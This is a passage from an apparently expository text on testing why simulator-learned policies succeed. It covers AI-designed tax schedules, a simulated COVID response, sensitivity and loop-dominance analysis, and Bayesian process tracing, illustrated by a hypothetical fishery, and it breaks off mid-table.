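One alternative explanation is the timing of income. High earners in Gather-Trade-Build learned to reduce their taxes by earning a lot in some years and little in others. Suppose the tax rate is 10% up to 40 coins, 60% from 40 to 160, and 10% above that. A worker who earns 120 coins in each of two years pays 52 coins a year, or 104 in total. One who earns 40 coins in the first year and 200 in the second pays 4 and then 80, or 84 in total. Nobody programmed this behaviour, and the workers didn't show it under a tax modelled on the US federal schedule, whose rates rise with income. The learned tax did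 better than the formula despite the avoidance. But a schedule that looks odd for a single year may make more sense when workers can move income between years, so trade may not fully explain the advantage.

In this simulator, the learned tax's advantage must come from the rates themselves rather than from adjusting them in response to the economy. The planner receives information about prices, trades and what each worker owns, and it can change the rates every year. But when Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legislative Models*, trained the planner again with every one of these inputs set to 1, it did just as well. They conclude that fixed tax rates are enough here.

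Gasztowtt and colleagues also compared the AI Economist's method with a much simpler search in three other simulated worlds. The simple search mostly repeats the best setting so far and sometimes tries another at random. It scored 44.0 in a shared orchard, against 44.7 for the AI Economist, and needed about 60% as many steps. It scored 24.0 against 23.5 in a room where players must pull a lever to open a door. It did much worse only in a version of the Cleanup game, with 38.2 against 43.9. Players in that game behave sensibly only if one of the three incentives is close to zero. The AI Economist could adjust that incentive separately, while the simple search had to try whole combinations.

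### Replacing the simulated people

Some advantages depend on how the simulated people behave, and analysts can test this by running the same policy with simulated people who behave differently. The Democratic AI team used rational players only to train a second rule. They could also have run the original rule, unchanged, with those players to find out whether its advantage depends on how the virtual players behave.

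Such swaps are easier when the model of people is a separate component. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner with this design. One part infers people's hidden traits, such as skill, from what they do and predicts how they will respond to a policy. Another part chooses the policy. In principle, analysts could keep the policy and replace the predictions with a rival model's.

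They can also replace the whole model of the economy. Rawat describes a study by Hinterlang and Taenzer (2024), who trained a rule for setting interest rates in a neural-network model of the US economy. A simple linear version reduced the central bank's losses, as defined by the objective, by more than 35% compared with familiar rules. The researchers then tested their learned rules in eleven economic models built by others, and inflation and output varied less than under the familiar rules. This is much stronger evidence than a high score in the original model, because an optimiser can't exploit errors in models it wasn't trained on. The eleven models may still share some mistakes, since economists tend to make similar assumptions.

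The size of an advantage can change a lot between simulators. Rawat also describes a later tax planner, in a simulator calibrated to US data, with a reported four-fold gain in output per person over the Saez formula. This can't be compared directly with the 8% in Gather-Trade-Build because the measures differ, but a gap that large is a reason for caution about quoting either figure as the amount by which learned taxes beat the formula.

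### Reading the weights of a pandemic policy

The same research group next tried a form of policy that people could read from the start. Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, simulated the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States. Each of the 50 state governors and the mayor of Washington, D.C. is an agent that sets restrictions at one of ten levels, and a federal planner decides how much money to pay people directly. Restrictions slow infections but raise unemployment.

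The policies are log-linear. For agent *i* on a given day, the probability of choosing level *j* is

P(level *j*) = exp(*bᵢⱼ* + Σₖ *Wₖⱼ* · *oᵢₖ*) / (the sum of the same expression over all ten levels)

The inputs *o* include the numbers of susceptible, infected, recovered and vaccinated people, as well as unemployment. Each weight *W* sets how an input affects the chance of choosing a level. All states share the same weights, but the constants *b* let some states be stricter than others.

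In the simulation, the learned policies imposed tight restrictions early and relaxed them sooner than the real governments did, with considerably fewer deaths but higher average unemployment. Trott and colleagues report that, in line with intuition, the weights made strict levels more likely when more people were susceptible or infected and less likely when more were recovered or vaccinated.

Those patterns are reassuring, but individual weights are harder to interpret than they look. Everyone in the simulator is susceptible, infected, recovered or vaccinated, so the four shares always add up to one. If we raise all four weights for a level by 1 and lower that level's constant by 1, every decision stays the same. A weight can therefore change sign without changing the policy, and only the differences between the four weights matter. Similarly, simulated deaths are always 2% of the "recovered"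 (which by convention include the dead), so we can shift weight between these two inputs without changing any decision.

The weights also show that the policies shifted strongly towards looser restrictions as time passed, whatever the state of the pandemic. Every simulated pandemic starts on 22 March 2020 and gets vaccines in January 2021, so the date reliably indicates how soon vaccines will arrive. In a real pandemic with a three-month delay in vaccination, loosening restrictions by date could be dangerous. Trott and colleagues point out that practitioners might want to make the policy rely less on the date. They could find out how much of the advantage depends on it by training without that input, or by varying when vaccines arrive.

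A list of weights works only for simple formulas, and even then it doesn't show which inputs matter at a particular time. Engineers who run reservoirs face the same problem with optimised rules for releasing water. *What Is Controlling Our Control Rules?* (Quinn, Reed and colleagues, 2019) addresses it with time-varying sensitivity analysis, which measures how strongly each input affects a decision at different times.

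For example, suppose two inputs, the water level and the expected inflow, vary independently and by similar amounts. In the flood season, a one-unit rise in expected inflow increases the release by four units, and a one-unit rise in the water level increases it by one. Variance depends on the square of each effect, so expected inflow accounts for 16/17, or 94%, of the variation in releases. In the dry season the two effects are swapped. Averaged over the year, the inputs would appear equally important, although in each season one of them accounts for 94% of the variation. A month-by-month analysis of the pandemic policies could show whether infections or the calendar led them to loosen restrictions.

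### Changing the score

The pandemic policies improved the federal planner's welfare measure by 4.7%. Each government's measure is

*F* = *α* · *H* + (1 − *α*) · *E*

where *H* is a health index based on deaths, *E* is an economic index, and *α* is the importance of health. Trott and colleagues chose values of *α* that would make the real policies' results optimal along an assumed trade-off between the two indices.

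They attribute the federal gain partly to the learned restrictions, which balanced deaths and unemployment better, and partly to the learned federal policy paying people only $35 billion, compared with $630 billion in reality. The lower payments are largely a result of the scoring. A dollar paid to people adds one dollar to their state's output, but the federal measure subtracts the cost of borrowing it, which is at least a dollar. A payment can therefore improve the federal score only if it leads a state to adopt stricter rules. The simulator also treats everyone in a state alike, so helping someone who has lost their job counts no more than helping someone who hasn't.

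The states' own measures include the payments as a benefit but leave out the borrowing. By those measures, only 33 of the 51 were better off under the learned policies. To separate the two sources of the federal gain, the team could have combined the learned restrictions with the real payments, and the real restrictions with the learned payments. Adding these to the two results they already had would give a four-way table like the one for sanctions and progressive shares.

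Trott and colleagues tested other values of *α*, but they trained new policies for each one. When they made health four times as important to the federal planner, relative to the economy, the planner's payments rose to an average of $4.4 trillion. The $35 billion therefore depends heavily on what the planner values, and is not a general finding that payments do little good.

Retraining shows that the optimiser can serve different objectives. To find out whether one policy's advantage depends on the objective, analysts should rescore the existing runs under different objectives, which needs no new simulations. Suppose a learned policy has a health index of 0.80 and an economic index of 0.60, while a baseline has 0.60 and 0.75. With *α* at 0.5, the learned policy scores higher, at 0.700 against 0.675. With *α* at 0.4, it scores lower, at 0.68 against 0.69. The two policies score the same when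 *α* is 3/7, or about 0.43. Readers can then decide whether they value health enough to prefer the learned policy.

### Looking for errors that reverse the result

Simulators are never exactly right, so an advantage that depends on precise settings isn't much use. Trott and colleagues tested for this by making infections respond up to 15% more or less strongly to restrictions, and unemployment up to 50% more or less strongly. The learned policies kept their advantage over the real ones in most combinations of these changes, but not in some of the more extreme ones.

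The team used the narrower range for the part of the simulator that fits worse. In the 2021 data, which the team had not used for fitting, the simulator accounted for 54% of the variation in unemployment but only 35% of the variation in deaths. A range of 15% seems small for a model that leaves so much of the variation unexplained, although these percentages don't directly measure the error in the effect of restrictions.

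The comparison also gives the learned policies the benefit of hindsight, which these tests don't address. Trott and colleagues fitted the simulator to data from all of 2020, then let the learned policies take over from March of that year. The real governors had to act without that data. Trott and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the later data stands in for expert knowledge and scientific estimates. Still, some of the 4.7% may come from hindsight. A fairer test would fit the simulator to the first few months, train the policies, and score them on the months that followed.

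Changing one or two settings can miss errors that are harmful only in combination. Suppose the learned rule in the bay has an advantage of ten tonnes. If the fish grow 10% more slowly than the simulator assumes, the advantage falls to eight. If the skippers copy 10% less, it also falls to eight. If both happen, the rule does two tonnes worse than the baseline. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible, since 20 settings with three values each have about 3.5 billion combinations.

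The economist John Miller proposed a solution in 1998, called active nonlinear tests. Analysts choose a plausible range for each setting and let an optimiser search for the combination that most weakens the result. Miller demonstrated the method on World3, the model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. For a learned rule, the optimiser would search for the settings that minimise the rule's advantage over the baseline. If it finds a plausible combination that removes the advantage, the analysts know which facts to check in the real world. If it finds none, that is only moderately reassuring, because the search may have missed one.

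A less demanding method is to screen the settings first. *Coordination and Control*, a study of reservoirs on the Upper Snake River in the western United States, uses the Method of Morris to find which settings of the release rules most affect the simulated flow of water. The method changes one setting at a time, starting from many combinations of settings. If a setting's effect varies a lot between starting points, the setting probably interacts with others or has a nonlinear effect.

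### Following the feedback loops

When a simulator consists of explicit equations, analysts can trace how effects feed back on themselves. System dynamics models quantities, such as populations, and the flows that change them. In these models, a feedback loop is a chain of influences that returns to where it started. For example, more fish produce more young, which become more fish, so this loop reinforces itself. More fish also lead to larger catches, which reduce the number of fish, so this second loop balances the first. Analysts of loop dominance study which loops mainly produce a model's behaviour at a given time.

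Analysts using the Loops that Matter method score each link in a loop by how much it contributes to the change in the next quantity. They multiply these scores to get a single score for the loop, as *The Concept of Average Loop Impact as a System-Wide Measure* (2020) explains. *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter* (2019) tests the method on three well-studied models, and its results apply only to the period that the analysts select. In the bay, the method would give a more detailed account than "closures are worth ten tonnes". It might show that copying drives landings upward in most years under the baseline rule, but loses its influence after each closure under the learned rule.

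The original scores had two flaws. Suppose the stock grows by 100 tonnes a year and boats catch 90, for a net gain of 10. The method divided each flow by the net change, so growth scored 100/10 = 10 and fishing scored −9. If the catch rises to 99 tonnes, the net gain falls to 1 and the scores jump to 100 and −99, although little has changed in the bay. The scores also depended on how the modeller wrote the flows. In the first example, splitting the growth into 150 tonnes of new fish and 50 tonnes of natural deaths replaces the score of 10 with scores of 15 and −5. *Improving Loops that Matter* (Schoenberg, Hayward and Eberlein, 2023) changed the formula so that the result no longer depends on how modellers write the flows.

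Large models have too many loops to examine one by one. *Finding the Loops that Matter* (2020) gives the example of Urban Dynamics, a city model with 43,722,744 loops, and develops ways to find the important ones without listing them all. Neural networks pose a different problem because a virtual player's next contribution depends on thousands of internal numbers with no everyday meaning. The links in a loop may therefore not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

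Loop scores also can't replace ablation. Schoenberg and Davidsen (2018) stress in *Understanding Model Behavior Using Loops That Matter* that their method uses the values from an ordinary run without altering them, so it describes what drove that run, not what would have happened without a particular loop. Even if copying has a high score, another process might have pushed landings up just as far without it. Only a run with copying switched off can show whether landings would still have risen as much.

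### What the simulator leaves out

All of these tests explain a rule's success inside a model, and they can't vary anything the model doesn't contain. Workers in Gather-Trade-Build can avoid tax by moving income between years, but they can't move abroad or hide what they earn, so changing the settings can't show how the learned tax would perform if people did either.

Trott and colleagues list similar gaps in the pandemic simulator. In it, infections never cross state lines, and people respond to restrictions the same way however long they have lived with them. If people in a strict state drove to bars in a neighbouring one, or stopped complying after a few months, the learned policies might save far fewer lives than they do in the simulator, and tests run in that simulator would not reveal the difference.

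## Process tracing and what counts as independent evidence

The simulator can't show whether real skippers copy last year's landings as the virtual ones do, and the harbour office has only one bay with one history. Political scientists face the same problem with revolutions and tax reforms, which nobody can rerun without the supposed cause. For such cases they use process tracing. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, compares it to detective work, in which the suspects are rival hypotheses and the clues are observations from within the case.

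Nobody has tried the four-year cycle in the bay. But suppose an oil spill closed it for all of 2011, and catches were unusually good for several years afterwards. The office wants to know whether the copying story explains the recovery.

### Links, rivals and traces

Researchers start by writing the story as a chain of links, each of which could turn out to be false:

1. The boats stay in harbour during the closure, so the skippers have no landings from that year.
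2. With nothing to copy, the skippers plan the next season around the legal quota.
3. They then land less above the quota than they did before the spill.
4. The smaller illegal catch lets the stock grow.
5. The larger stock raises catches in later years.

A skipper might plan around the quota in January and still overfish in June because the fishing is good. In that case the second link holds and the third fails.

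The office also needs a list of rival explanations, and a prediction of what each would have left behind.

| Explanation of the recovery | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Copying | The illegal catch falls in the first season back, then creeps up a little every year |
| Inspectors, who came because of the spill | The illegal catch falls while they are there and jumps when they leave |
| Undisturbed spawning | Unusually many fish born in 2011, but no fall in the illegal catch |
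| A good year for young fish | Unusually many fish born in 2011 in neighbouring bays too, including bays that stayed open |

The office should fill in the right-hand column before it opens the records, because afterwards it is easy to read almost any record as support for the office's preferred explanation.

Several of these causes may have acted together. Fairfield and Charman (2015), in *Formal Bayesian Process Tracing*, suggest listing such mixtures as separate hypotheses. For the bay, the hypotheses might be "mostly copying", "mostly spawning" and "both about equally".

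Useful traces can also lie outside the causal chain. In Collier's main example, the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", a racehorse's trainer plans to injure the horse with a surgical knife. Some sheep have gone lame, which suggests he had been practising on them. Similarly, skippers in the bay who had nothing to copy might have telephoned the office to ask what the quota was.

### Four tests and the odds

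The value of a trace depends on the chance of finding it if the link holds and the chance of finding it if the link doesn't hold. Process tracers distinguish four kinds of test, named by the political scientist Stephen Van Evera.

- A *straw in the wind* is only slightly more likely if the link holds, so it proves little either way.
- A *hoop test* looks for something the link would almost certainly leave behind, but that could easily turn up without it. A link that fails is in serious trouble, while a link that passes gains little.
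- A *smoking gun* is unlikely even if the link holds, but much less likely if it doesn't. Finding it is strong support, and not finding it means little.
- A *doubly decisive* test looks for something very likely if the link holds and very unlikely otherwise, so either result is informative.

Bayes' rule gives the size of each change. In its odds form, it is

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the link holds) / P(evidence if it doesn't)

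Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 75%. Each winter, the skippers order ice for the coming season. If they planned around the quota after the spill, the office puts the chance that their orders shrank at 0.95. If they did not, the chance is still 0.6, because people who have just lost a year's income may cut their orders anyway. In this hoop test, finding smaller orders multiplies the odds that the link holds by 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6, and finding that the orders did not shrink multiplies them by 0.05/0.4, or 0.125. From even odds, the probability that the link holds rises to 61% in the first case and falls to 11% in the second.

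The office also looks for a skipper's diary from that winter in which he explains that he planned by the quota because he had no last season to go by. Few skippers keep diaries, so the chance of finding such an entry is only 0.3 even if the link holds. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.03. Finding the entry therefore multiplies the odds that the link holds by 10, and not finding it multiplies them by 0.7/0.97, or about 0.72. Starting from even odds, the probability that the link holds rises to 91% if the office finds the entry and falls to 42% if it doesn't.

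| Test | Chance of the trace if the link holds | Chance if it doesn't | Finding it multiplies the odds by | Not finding it multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.125 |
| Smoking gun | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 0.72 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.03 | 32 | 0.05 |

The four names mark regions on a continuous scale. Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, points out that some hoop tests are harder to pass than others, and that passing a hard one is real support. For example, the economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen argued that women had unusually high status in the Indian state of Kerala. If so, women's literacy and life expectancy should be high there. Kerala did well on both, which few poor regions did, so a false hypothesis would probably have failed the test. Similarly, if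 smaller ice orders had a chance of only 0.1 without the link, finding them would multiply the odds of the link by 9.5.

A single doubly decisive trace is rare in social science, as Collier notes, but several tests together can be equally decisive. In "Silver Blaze", a blow has shattered the trainer's skull. Someone had drugged the stable boy with opium hidden in a curry. Only a member of the trainer's household could have done this, which clears the main suspect, an outsider. The trainer could not have struck himself so hard. That leaves the horse as the killer, although only weaker clues implicate it directly.

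Elimination works only if the list of possible causes is complete. The harbour office might rule out spawning, inspectors and a good year for young fish, and conclude that copying was the cause, when the real cause was that the owners of the three largest boats had sold them during the closure.

### From links to a chain

Suppose the office tests all five links and becomes 90% confident in each. If the links are independent, meaning that the truth of one doesn't change the probability of another, the chance that the whole chain holds is

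0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

To be 90% confident in the chain, the office would need to be about 98% confident in every link.

Links may not be independent. For example, skippers who respect the quota when they plan probably also respect it at sea. If the five links always held or failed together, the probability of the whole chain would be 0.9, the same as for each link. If no two links ever failed in the same case, it would be only 0.5.

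Effort is best spent on the weakest link. If four links each have a probability of 0.9 and a fifth has 0.5, the whole chain has a probability of 0.33. Making one of the strong links certain raises that to only 0.36, while raising the weak one to 0.9 brings it to 0.59.

The 0.59 is the probability that this story is right, not the probability that the closure raised catches. Even if the third link is false, the closure may have raised them through spawning.

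### The dispute over numbers

The numbers in these examples are invented, and researchers disagree about whether to use such numbers in real cases. Andrew Bennett, a political scientist who has done much to develop the method, favours explicit numbers, partly because words like "likely" mean different things to different people. Process tracers have to judge how probable their evidence is under each explanation anyway, and readers can challenge a written judgement more easily.

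Fairfield, a political scientist, and Charman, a physicist, agree that Bayes' rule is the right foundation but have doubts about the numbers. They tried a full calculation for a 2005 tax reform in Chile, with four explanations and six pieces of evidence. They had to revise their probabilities several times, and could not be sure of reaching the same values if they started again. The write-up was longer than Fairfield's original article, which had also covered three other cases. They warn that numbers can hide vagueness behind false precision. The diary entry, for example, multiplies the odds by 10 if the chance of such an entry without the link is 0.03, but by 30 if that chance is 0.01, and hardly anyone can tell those two probabilities apart by intuition.

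Verbal judgements are just as arbitrary, though, and they make it harder to see how much the conclusion depends on them. Fairfield and Charman repeated their calculation with three sets of starting probabilities and with stronger and weaker readings of the evidence. They found that only a reader with extreme starting probabilities, or a very low opinion of the evidence, would remain unconvinced. They recommend using numbers mainly to find where people disagree and to train intuition.

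Fairfield and Charman also show how much can depend on a vaguely stated rival explanation. In one of Bennett's examples, he gives a starting probability of 40% to the explanation that a moral taboo stopped the United States from using nuclear weapons again after 1945. The evidence is that officials discussed moral constraints, which he considers 90% likely if the taboo explanation is true and 70% likely otherwise. This evidence raises the probability of the taboo explanation to 46%. Fairfield and Charman split "otherwise" into two rivals, fear of retaliation and doubts about the weapons' military usefulness, each with a starting probability of 30%. They keep the likelihood of the evidence at 70% under the first rival but set it at 30% under the second, arguing that leaders who merely thought the weapons useless had less reason to talk about morality. The same evidence then raises the probability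 of the taboo explanation to 55%.

Mahoney instead uses necessary and sufficient conditions. Passing a hoop test is necessary for a hypothesis to be true, and passing a smoking-gun test is sufficient. To test whether one event was necessary for another, researchers can look for a step in between. Drèze and Sen's work suggests that widespread education for girls was necessary for women's high status in Kerala, and that progressive public policy was necessary for that education. If both claims are true, the policy was necessary for the high status. Researchers don't have to invent probabilities to reach this conclusion, and it is certain if both claims are certain.

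General truths without exceptions are hard to find. "Skippers with no landings to copy go back to the quota" surely has exceptions. Mahoney accepts that a test based on a generalisation with exceptions becomes a straw-in-the-wind test, and that several such tests can add up to strong support. For most policies, the analyst therefore still has to judge probabilities, in words if not in numbers.

Fairfield and Charman would drop the four test types, because tests of different types can be equally strong. A trace with a 0.9 chance of being found if the explanation is true and a 0.3 chance if it is false looks like a hoop test. One with chances of 0.15 and 0.05 looks more like a smoking gun, but finding either trace multiplies the odds of the explanation by 3. The types are still useful when a trace is missing, since the absence of the first trace multiplies the odds by 0.14 and the absence of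 the second by 0.89.

Zaks (2020) makes a more fundamental criticism in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, arguing that Bayesian process tracing currently introduces more bias than it corrects. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) defend the method in *Understanding Bayesianism* and try to correct what they see as misunderstandings about rival hypotheses and evidence. In *Return to the Scene of the Crime*, Zaks (2022) then applies the method to an invented murder. A witness saw Adam's car near the scene, a receipt places Bertrand at a distant restaurant, and Bertrand left a voice message asking the victim to deliver some papers nearby. The three hypotheses are that Adam acted alone, that Bertrand acted alone, and that Bertrand lured the victim to Adam. Zaks starts with equal probabilities and arrives at 92% for the conspiracy, although no evidence connects the two men.

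Much of that 92% comes from the probability assigned to the conspiracy at the start. If the conspiracy starts at 5%, and the remaining 95% is split equally between the two explanations in which one man acted alone, the same evidence raises it to only 56%. Zaks is right that the procedure can produce unjustified confidence, but because the numbers are explicit, anyone can see where that confidence came from, which would have been harder with a verbal argument for the conspiracy.

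For a policy, rough numbers seem worth having as long as analysts also report how the result changes under other reasonable values. They are especially useful for causal chains, because multiplying the probabilities of five "very likely" links shows that the whole chain may be only slightly more likely than not.

### What process tracing can't measure

Process tracing can help to explain how and why a cause produced a result, but it can't estimate the net effect of an intervention. *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide from the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), describes it as a method for outcomes that are already known.

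The office might confirm all five links and still not know whether copying accounted for nine of the extra tonnes or half a tonne. The skippers lose a whole year's catch in a closure, so if the links hold but the effect is small, regular closures would leave them worse off. To estimate the effect, the office would have to compare years or bays with and without closures, ideally in a trial.

Tracing one case also doesn't show how often the same chain would operate elsewhere. The 2011 skippers may have been unusually cautious after a year without income. Careful reasoning also can't make up for thin records. If nobody recorded ice orders or illegal catches, the office should end up about as uncertain as it began.

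### Evidence the simulator has already used

Suppose the modellers had trained the virtual skippers on logbooks from 2000 to 2010. The virtual skippers would copy because the logbooks contain that pattern, so the simulator and the logbooks would count as one piece of evidence. An analyst who then found the copying pattern in the same logbooks would not have shown that the real world confirms the simulator.

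Fairfield and Charman (2018), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Iterative Research in Qualitative Social Science*, set out the underlying rule. In logic, "X and X" is the same as "X", so a fact that enters a calculation twice should count only once. They are writing about fieldwork, but the rule applies equally to simulators. Once we know the training data and the code, the simulator's output is fixed apart from its random numbers, whatever real skippers do. Therefore

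P(output if the link holds, given the data and code) / P(output if it doesn't, given the data and code) = 1

and the output leaves the odds unchanged. The logbooks themselves may be good evidence that skippers copy. They provide it once, and their weight doesn't grow when a neural network learns to imitate them.

Simulator runs also can't confirm a theory that the modellers wrote into the simulator. If an equation makes fish breed better in closed years, a run in which closures produce more young fish only repeats the assumption. The study that supplied the equation may support the link between closures and breeding, but citing it again after the optimiser has found a policy doesn't add independent evidence.

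It is harder to judge whether evidence that suggested an explanation can also support it. Fairfield and Charman argue that it can, because only the logical relation between the two matters, not which came first. But they also penalise explanations made to fit the evidence. Suppose a stranger at a party offers us a pack of cards and we draw the six of spades. This draw would be certain if the stranger had a trick pack that forces the six of spades, while a fair pack gives it a chance of 1 in 52. But before the draw there were 52 such trick-pack hypotheses, one for each card, so each gets only 1/52 of the probability that the pack is a trick one. The two factors of 52 cancel, so the draw is no evidence of a trick.

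An analyst who watches a few simulated runs and then writes an explanation to fit them is in a similar position, except that nobody knows how many other explanations would have fitted other runs. This makes the penalty hard to calculate and easy to forget, so it is safer to look for new evidence. For a policy found in a simulator, evidence is independent if nobody used it to build the simulator, train the optimiser or write the explanation.

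Evidence that is independent of the simulator may still depend on other evidence. Fairfield and Charman (2015) emphasise that independence is a relation between pieces of evidence under a given hypothesis, not a property of a source. An informant who tells the same story as a newspaper article may have read the article. Suppose ten skippers each tell the office that they went back to the quota in 2012, and that one such statement alone would multiply the odds by 3. Ten independent statements would multiply them by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. If all ten skippers are repeating what one of them said in the pub, the correct factor is close to 3.

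The table ranks evidence from the least independent to the most.

| Evidence | What connects it to the explanation | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator runs, including ablations | The explanation describes them | What follows from the model's assumptions |
| Data that trained the virtual players, and studies behind the model's equations | The simulator already contains them | Some support for a link, but only once |
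| Records from the same source that the modellers held back | They share people, places and methods of measurement | Whether the virtual players can predict behaviour they were not trained on |
| A new trial by the same team | It shares the team's design and expectations | Whether new people behave as predicted in that setting |
| Studies by other teams after publication | Those teams know the explanation | Whether a link holds in other settings |
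| Field evidence that others gathered before anyone found the policy | Nothing, unless the modellers used it | Whether a link holds where nobody was looking for it |

For the Democratic AI rule, the pilot sessions count as training data because the virtual players were trained on them. The final votes come from a new trial by the same team.

Independent evidence can still be weak. A fifty-year-old study of herring boats may be completely independent of the simulator but have little relevance to this bay. A new trial by the original team may be less independent, yet could be a severe test. Old field evidence can also mislead if analysts search a large literature and cite only the studies that agree with them. They can guard against this by deciding before they start reading how they will search and which results would count against the link.

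### When the policy has no history

Process tracing explains an outcome that has already happened. A policy that an optimiser has just found has no outcome yet, so the office can't trace how the four-year cycle raised catches.

The office can still test the links separately in analogous cases, such as the oil spill or perhaps a closure in another bay. Mahoney observes that links between neighbouring steps are often easier to establish than a connection between distant ones, since they may depend on facts about behaviour that hardly anyone disputes. A chain of small steps therefore gives the office more links to check against evidence from elsewhere.

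Each analogy adds an assumption. Suppose the office is 95% confident that skippers went back to the quota after the spill, and 80% confident that a planned closure resembles the spill in the ways that matter. If it doesn't, the office considers the link as likely to hold as not. Its confidence in the link for the new policy is then

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86

Five independent links at 0.86 give a chain of 0.47.

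The resemblance here is doubtful because nobody saw the spill coming, whereas skippers could prepare for a planned closure. And if the evidence for each link comes from a different place, no single case shows the whole chain working. One bay might show that a closure reduces illegal catches by 5%, and another fishery that its stock recovered after illegal catches fell by 30%. Both links would have support, but a 5% reduction may be too small for the stock to recover.

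A pilot can test the links together under the actual rule. The office could announce a closure in one inlet, write down what each link predicts, and arrange in advance to record ice orders, landings and the ages of the fish. Unlike historians, who depend on the records that survive, the designers of a pilot can choose what to record. But they have to expect people to react to the measurement. If the skippers know that the office is watching for illegal catches, some may land their fish at night, and the third link would appear to hold when it doesn't. An independent survey of the stock would help reveal this.

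Some links also take longer to test than others. The first season after the closure would show whether the skippers had gone back to the quota, but the effect on later catches depends on fish that need years to grow. And a single closure can't show how skippers behave once they have learned to expect one every four years. Observing three closures at that interval would take at least eight years.

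## Checking the Democratic AI explanation one causal link at a time

Koster and colleagues explain the popularity of their learned rule in a few sentences about relative pay, free riders and the balance between earnings and equality. As a causal chain, the explanation looks like this:

1. Paying people according to the fraction of their endowment they contribute makes the poorer players contribute.
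2. Paying almost nothing for small contributions deters free riding.
3. The head player, who has the most coins, keeps contributing.
4. The common fund therefore grows.
5. Players vote for the rule because of these features.

Each claim has a rival that could also fit the published votes.

| Claim | Rival |
|---|---|
| Relative pay makes poorer players contribute | Poorer players give a large fraction under any rule |
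| Near-zero pay deters free riding | Steep rewards for large contributions do the work |
| The head player keeps contributing | The head player gives up, and the tails carry the fund |
| The fund grows | The fund is no larger, and the rule only divides it differently |
| People vote for these features | People vote for whatever paid them more |

Other researchers have tested most of these points in experiments unrelated to DeepMind's simulator, but not all of that work is independent of the explanation. For example, Koster and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach when they conclude that people prefer rules that punish free riders. Because that experiment helped to suggest the explanation, a later replication is a better test of the explanation than the original.

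### Poorer players gave a larger fraction anyway

In *Income and wealth heterogeneity in the voluntary provision of linear public goods*, Buckley and Croson (2006) had nine groups of four play ten rounds of a game much like DeepMind's under equal sharing. Two players in each group received 25 tokens a round and two received 50. Regardless of income, each player earned one cent for every token they kept and half a cent for every token anyone in the group contributed.

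The poorer players gave about as many tokens as the richer ones, so they gave a larger fraction of their income, by about 11 percentage points. If people wanted to equalise earnings, the richer players would have given the larger fraction. Buckley and Croson suggest that people instead feel obliged to give a fair share, a quarter of the group's total, whatever their income.

The regression overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats each person's ten decisions as ten separate observations. If everyone repeated the same choice in each round, the *t*-statistic would fall from 3.89 to about 1.2, and the right figure is somewhere in between. But Koster and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own game. Under equal sharing, tail players contributed a larger fraction of their coins when they had fewer.

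Relative pay could still add to this. Suppose the tails have four coins each and everyone else contributes everything. A tail who contributes all four coins instead of none gains 4.8 coins under the liberal egalitarian rule and 2.4 under the libertarian rule, but loses 2.4 under equal sharing. Relative pay doubles the reward for contributing, compared with paying per coin contributed. But a purely self-interested tail would contribute everything under both the liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules, so the doubling may change little. The published tests compare rounds and endowments within each rule, but they don't compare the tails' contributions between rules.

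Buckley and Croson's result is straw-in-the-wind evidence against this part of the explanation. The rival explanation predicts the result, but the result doesn't rule out an extra effect of relative pay. The evidence is also quite independent, since it predates the learned rule by more than a decade and Koster and colleagues cite it only for the general point that unequal endowments can affect contributions.

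### Steep rewards without a threshold

Falkinger, Fehr and colleagues (2000), in *A simple mechanism for the efficient provision of public goods*, compared groups that had a strong incentive to free ride with groups under a scheme that taxes people who contribute less than the average and subsidises those who contribute more. They report that the scheme produced immediate and large gains in efficiency across many different settings.

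In DeepMind's game, a scheme like this would pay player *i*

*yᵢ* = 1.6*m* + *t* · (*cᵢ* − *m*)

where *cᵢ* is the player's contribution, *m* is the average contribution of all four players and *t* is the rate of tax and subsidy. The first term is an equal share of the pot. One more coin from a player raises *m* by a quarter of a coin, so it returns 0.4 + 0.75*t* coins to that player. Contributing therefore pays once *t* is above 0.8. At *t* = 1.6 the formula reduces to 1.6*cᵢ*, which is the libertarian rule.

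So the learned rule had to beat a baseline that was already a scheme of this type. The experiments by Falkinger and colleagues are good evidence that people contribute more when their pay follows their contributions. They provide almost no evidence about the threshold, because we would expect the same result whether or not near-zero pay for small contributions has an effect of its own. They do make the rival explanation more credible, since steep rewards raised contributions without any threshold.

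### Sanctions in eight samples

In an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, groups of 12 played 30 rounds, and at the start of every round each person chose to join a community with sanctions or one without. Each person then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied each community's contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally among its members. Everyone then received 20 more tokens, which people in the sanctioning community could spend on rewarding or punishing each other. A token spent on rewarding someone gave them one token, and a token spent on punishing someone took away three.

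Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with the original software and instructions. They recruited 144 people at each of seven European laboratories, 1,008 in all, compared with 84 in the original. Before collecting data, they set three criteria for the final round: a large majority in the sanctioning community, higher contributions there and higher earnings there. Five of the seven laboratories met all three.

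The table shows average contributions and earnings in the final round, with the sanctioning community first. The last column shows the tokens per person lost to sanctioning. Without sanctions, a community that contributes *c* tokens per person earns 40 + 0.6*c* per person, so the loss is that amount minus actual earnings.

| Sample | Chose sanctions, first round | Chose sanctions, last round | Contributions | Earnings | Lost to sanctioning |
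|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37% | 93% | 19.3 / 3.2 | 51.4 / 41.9 | 0.2 |
| Bologna | 59% | 81% | 16.1 / 3.0 | 48.0 / 41.8 | 1.6 |
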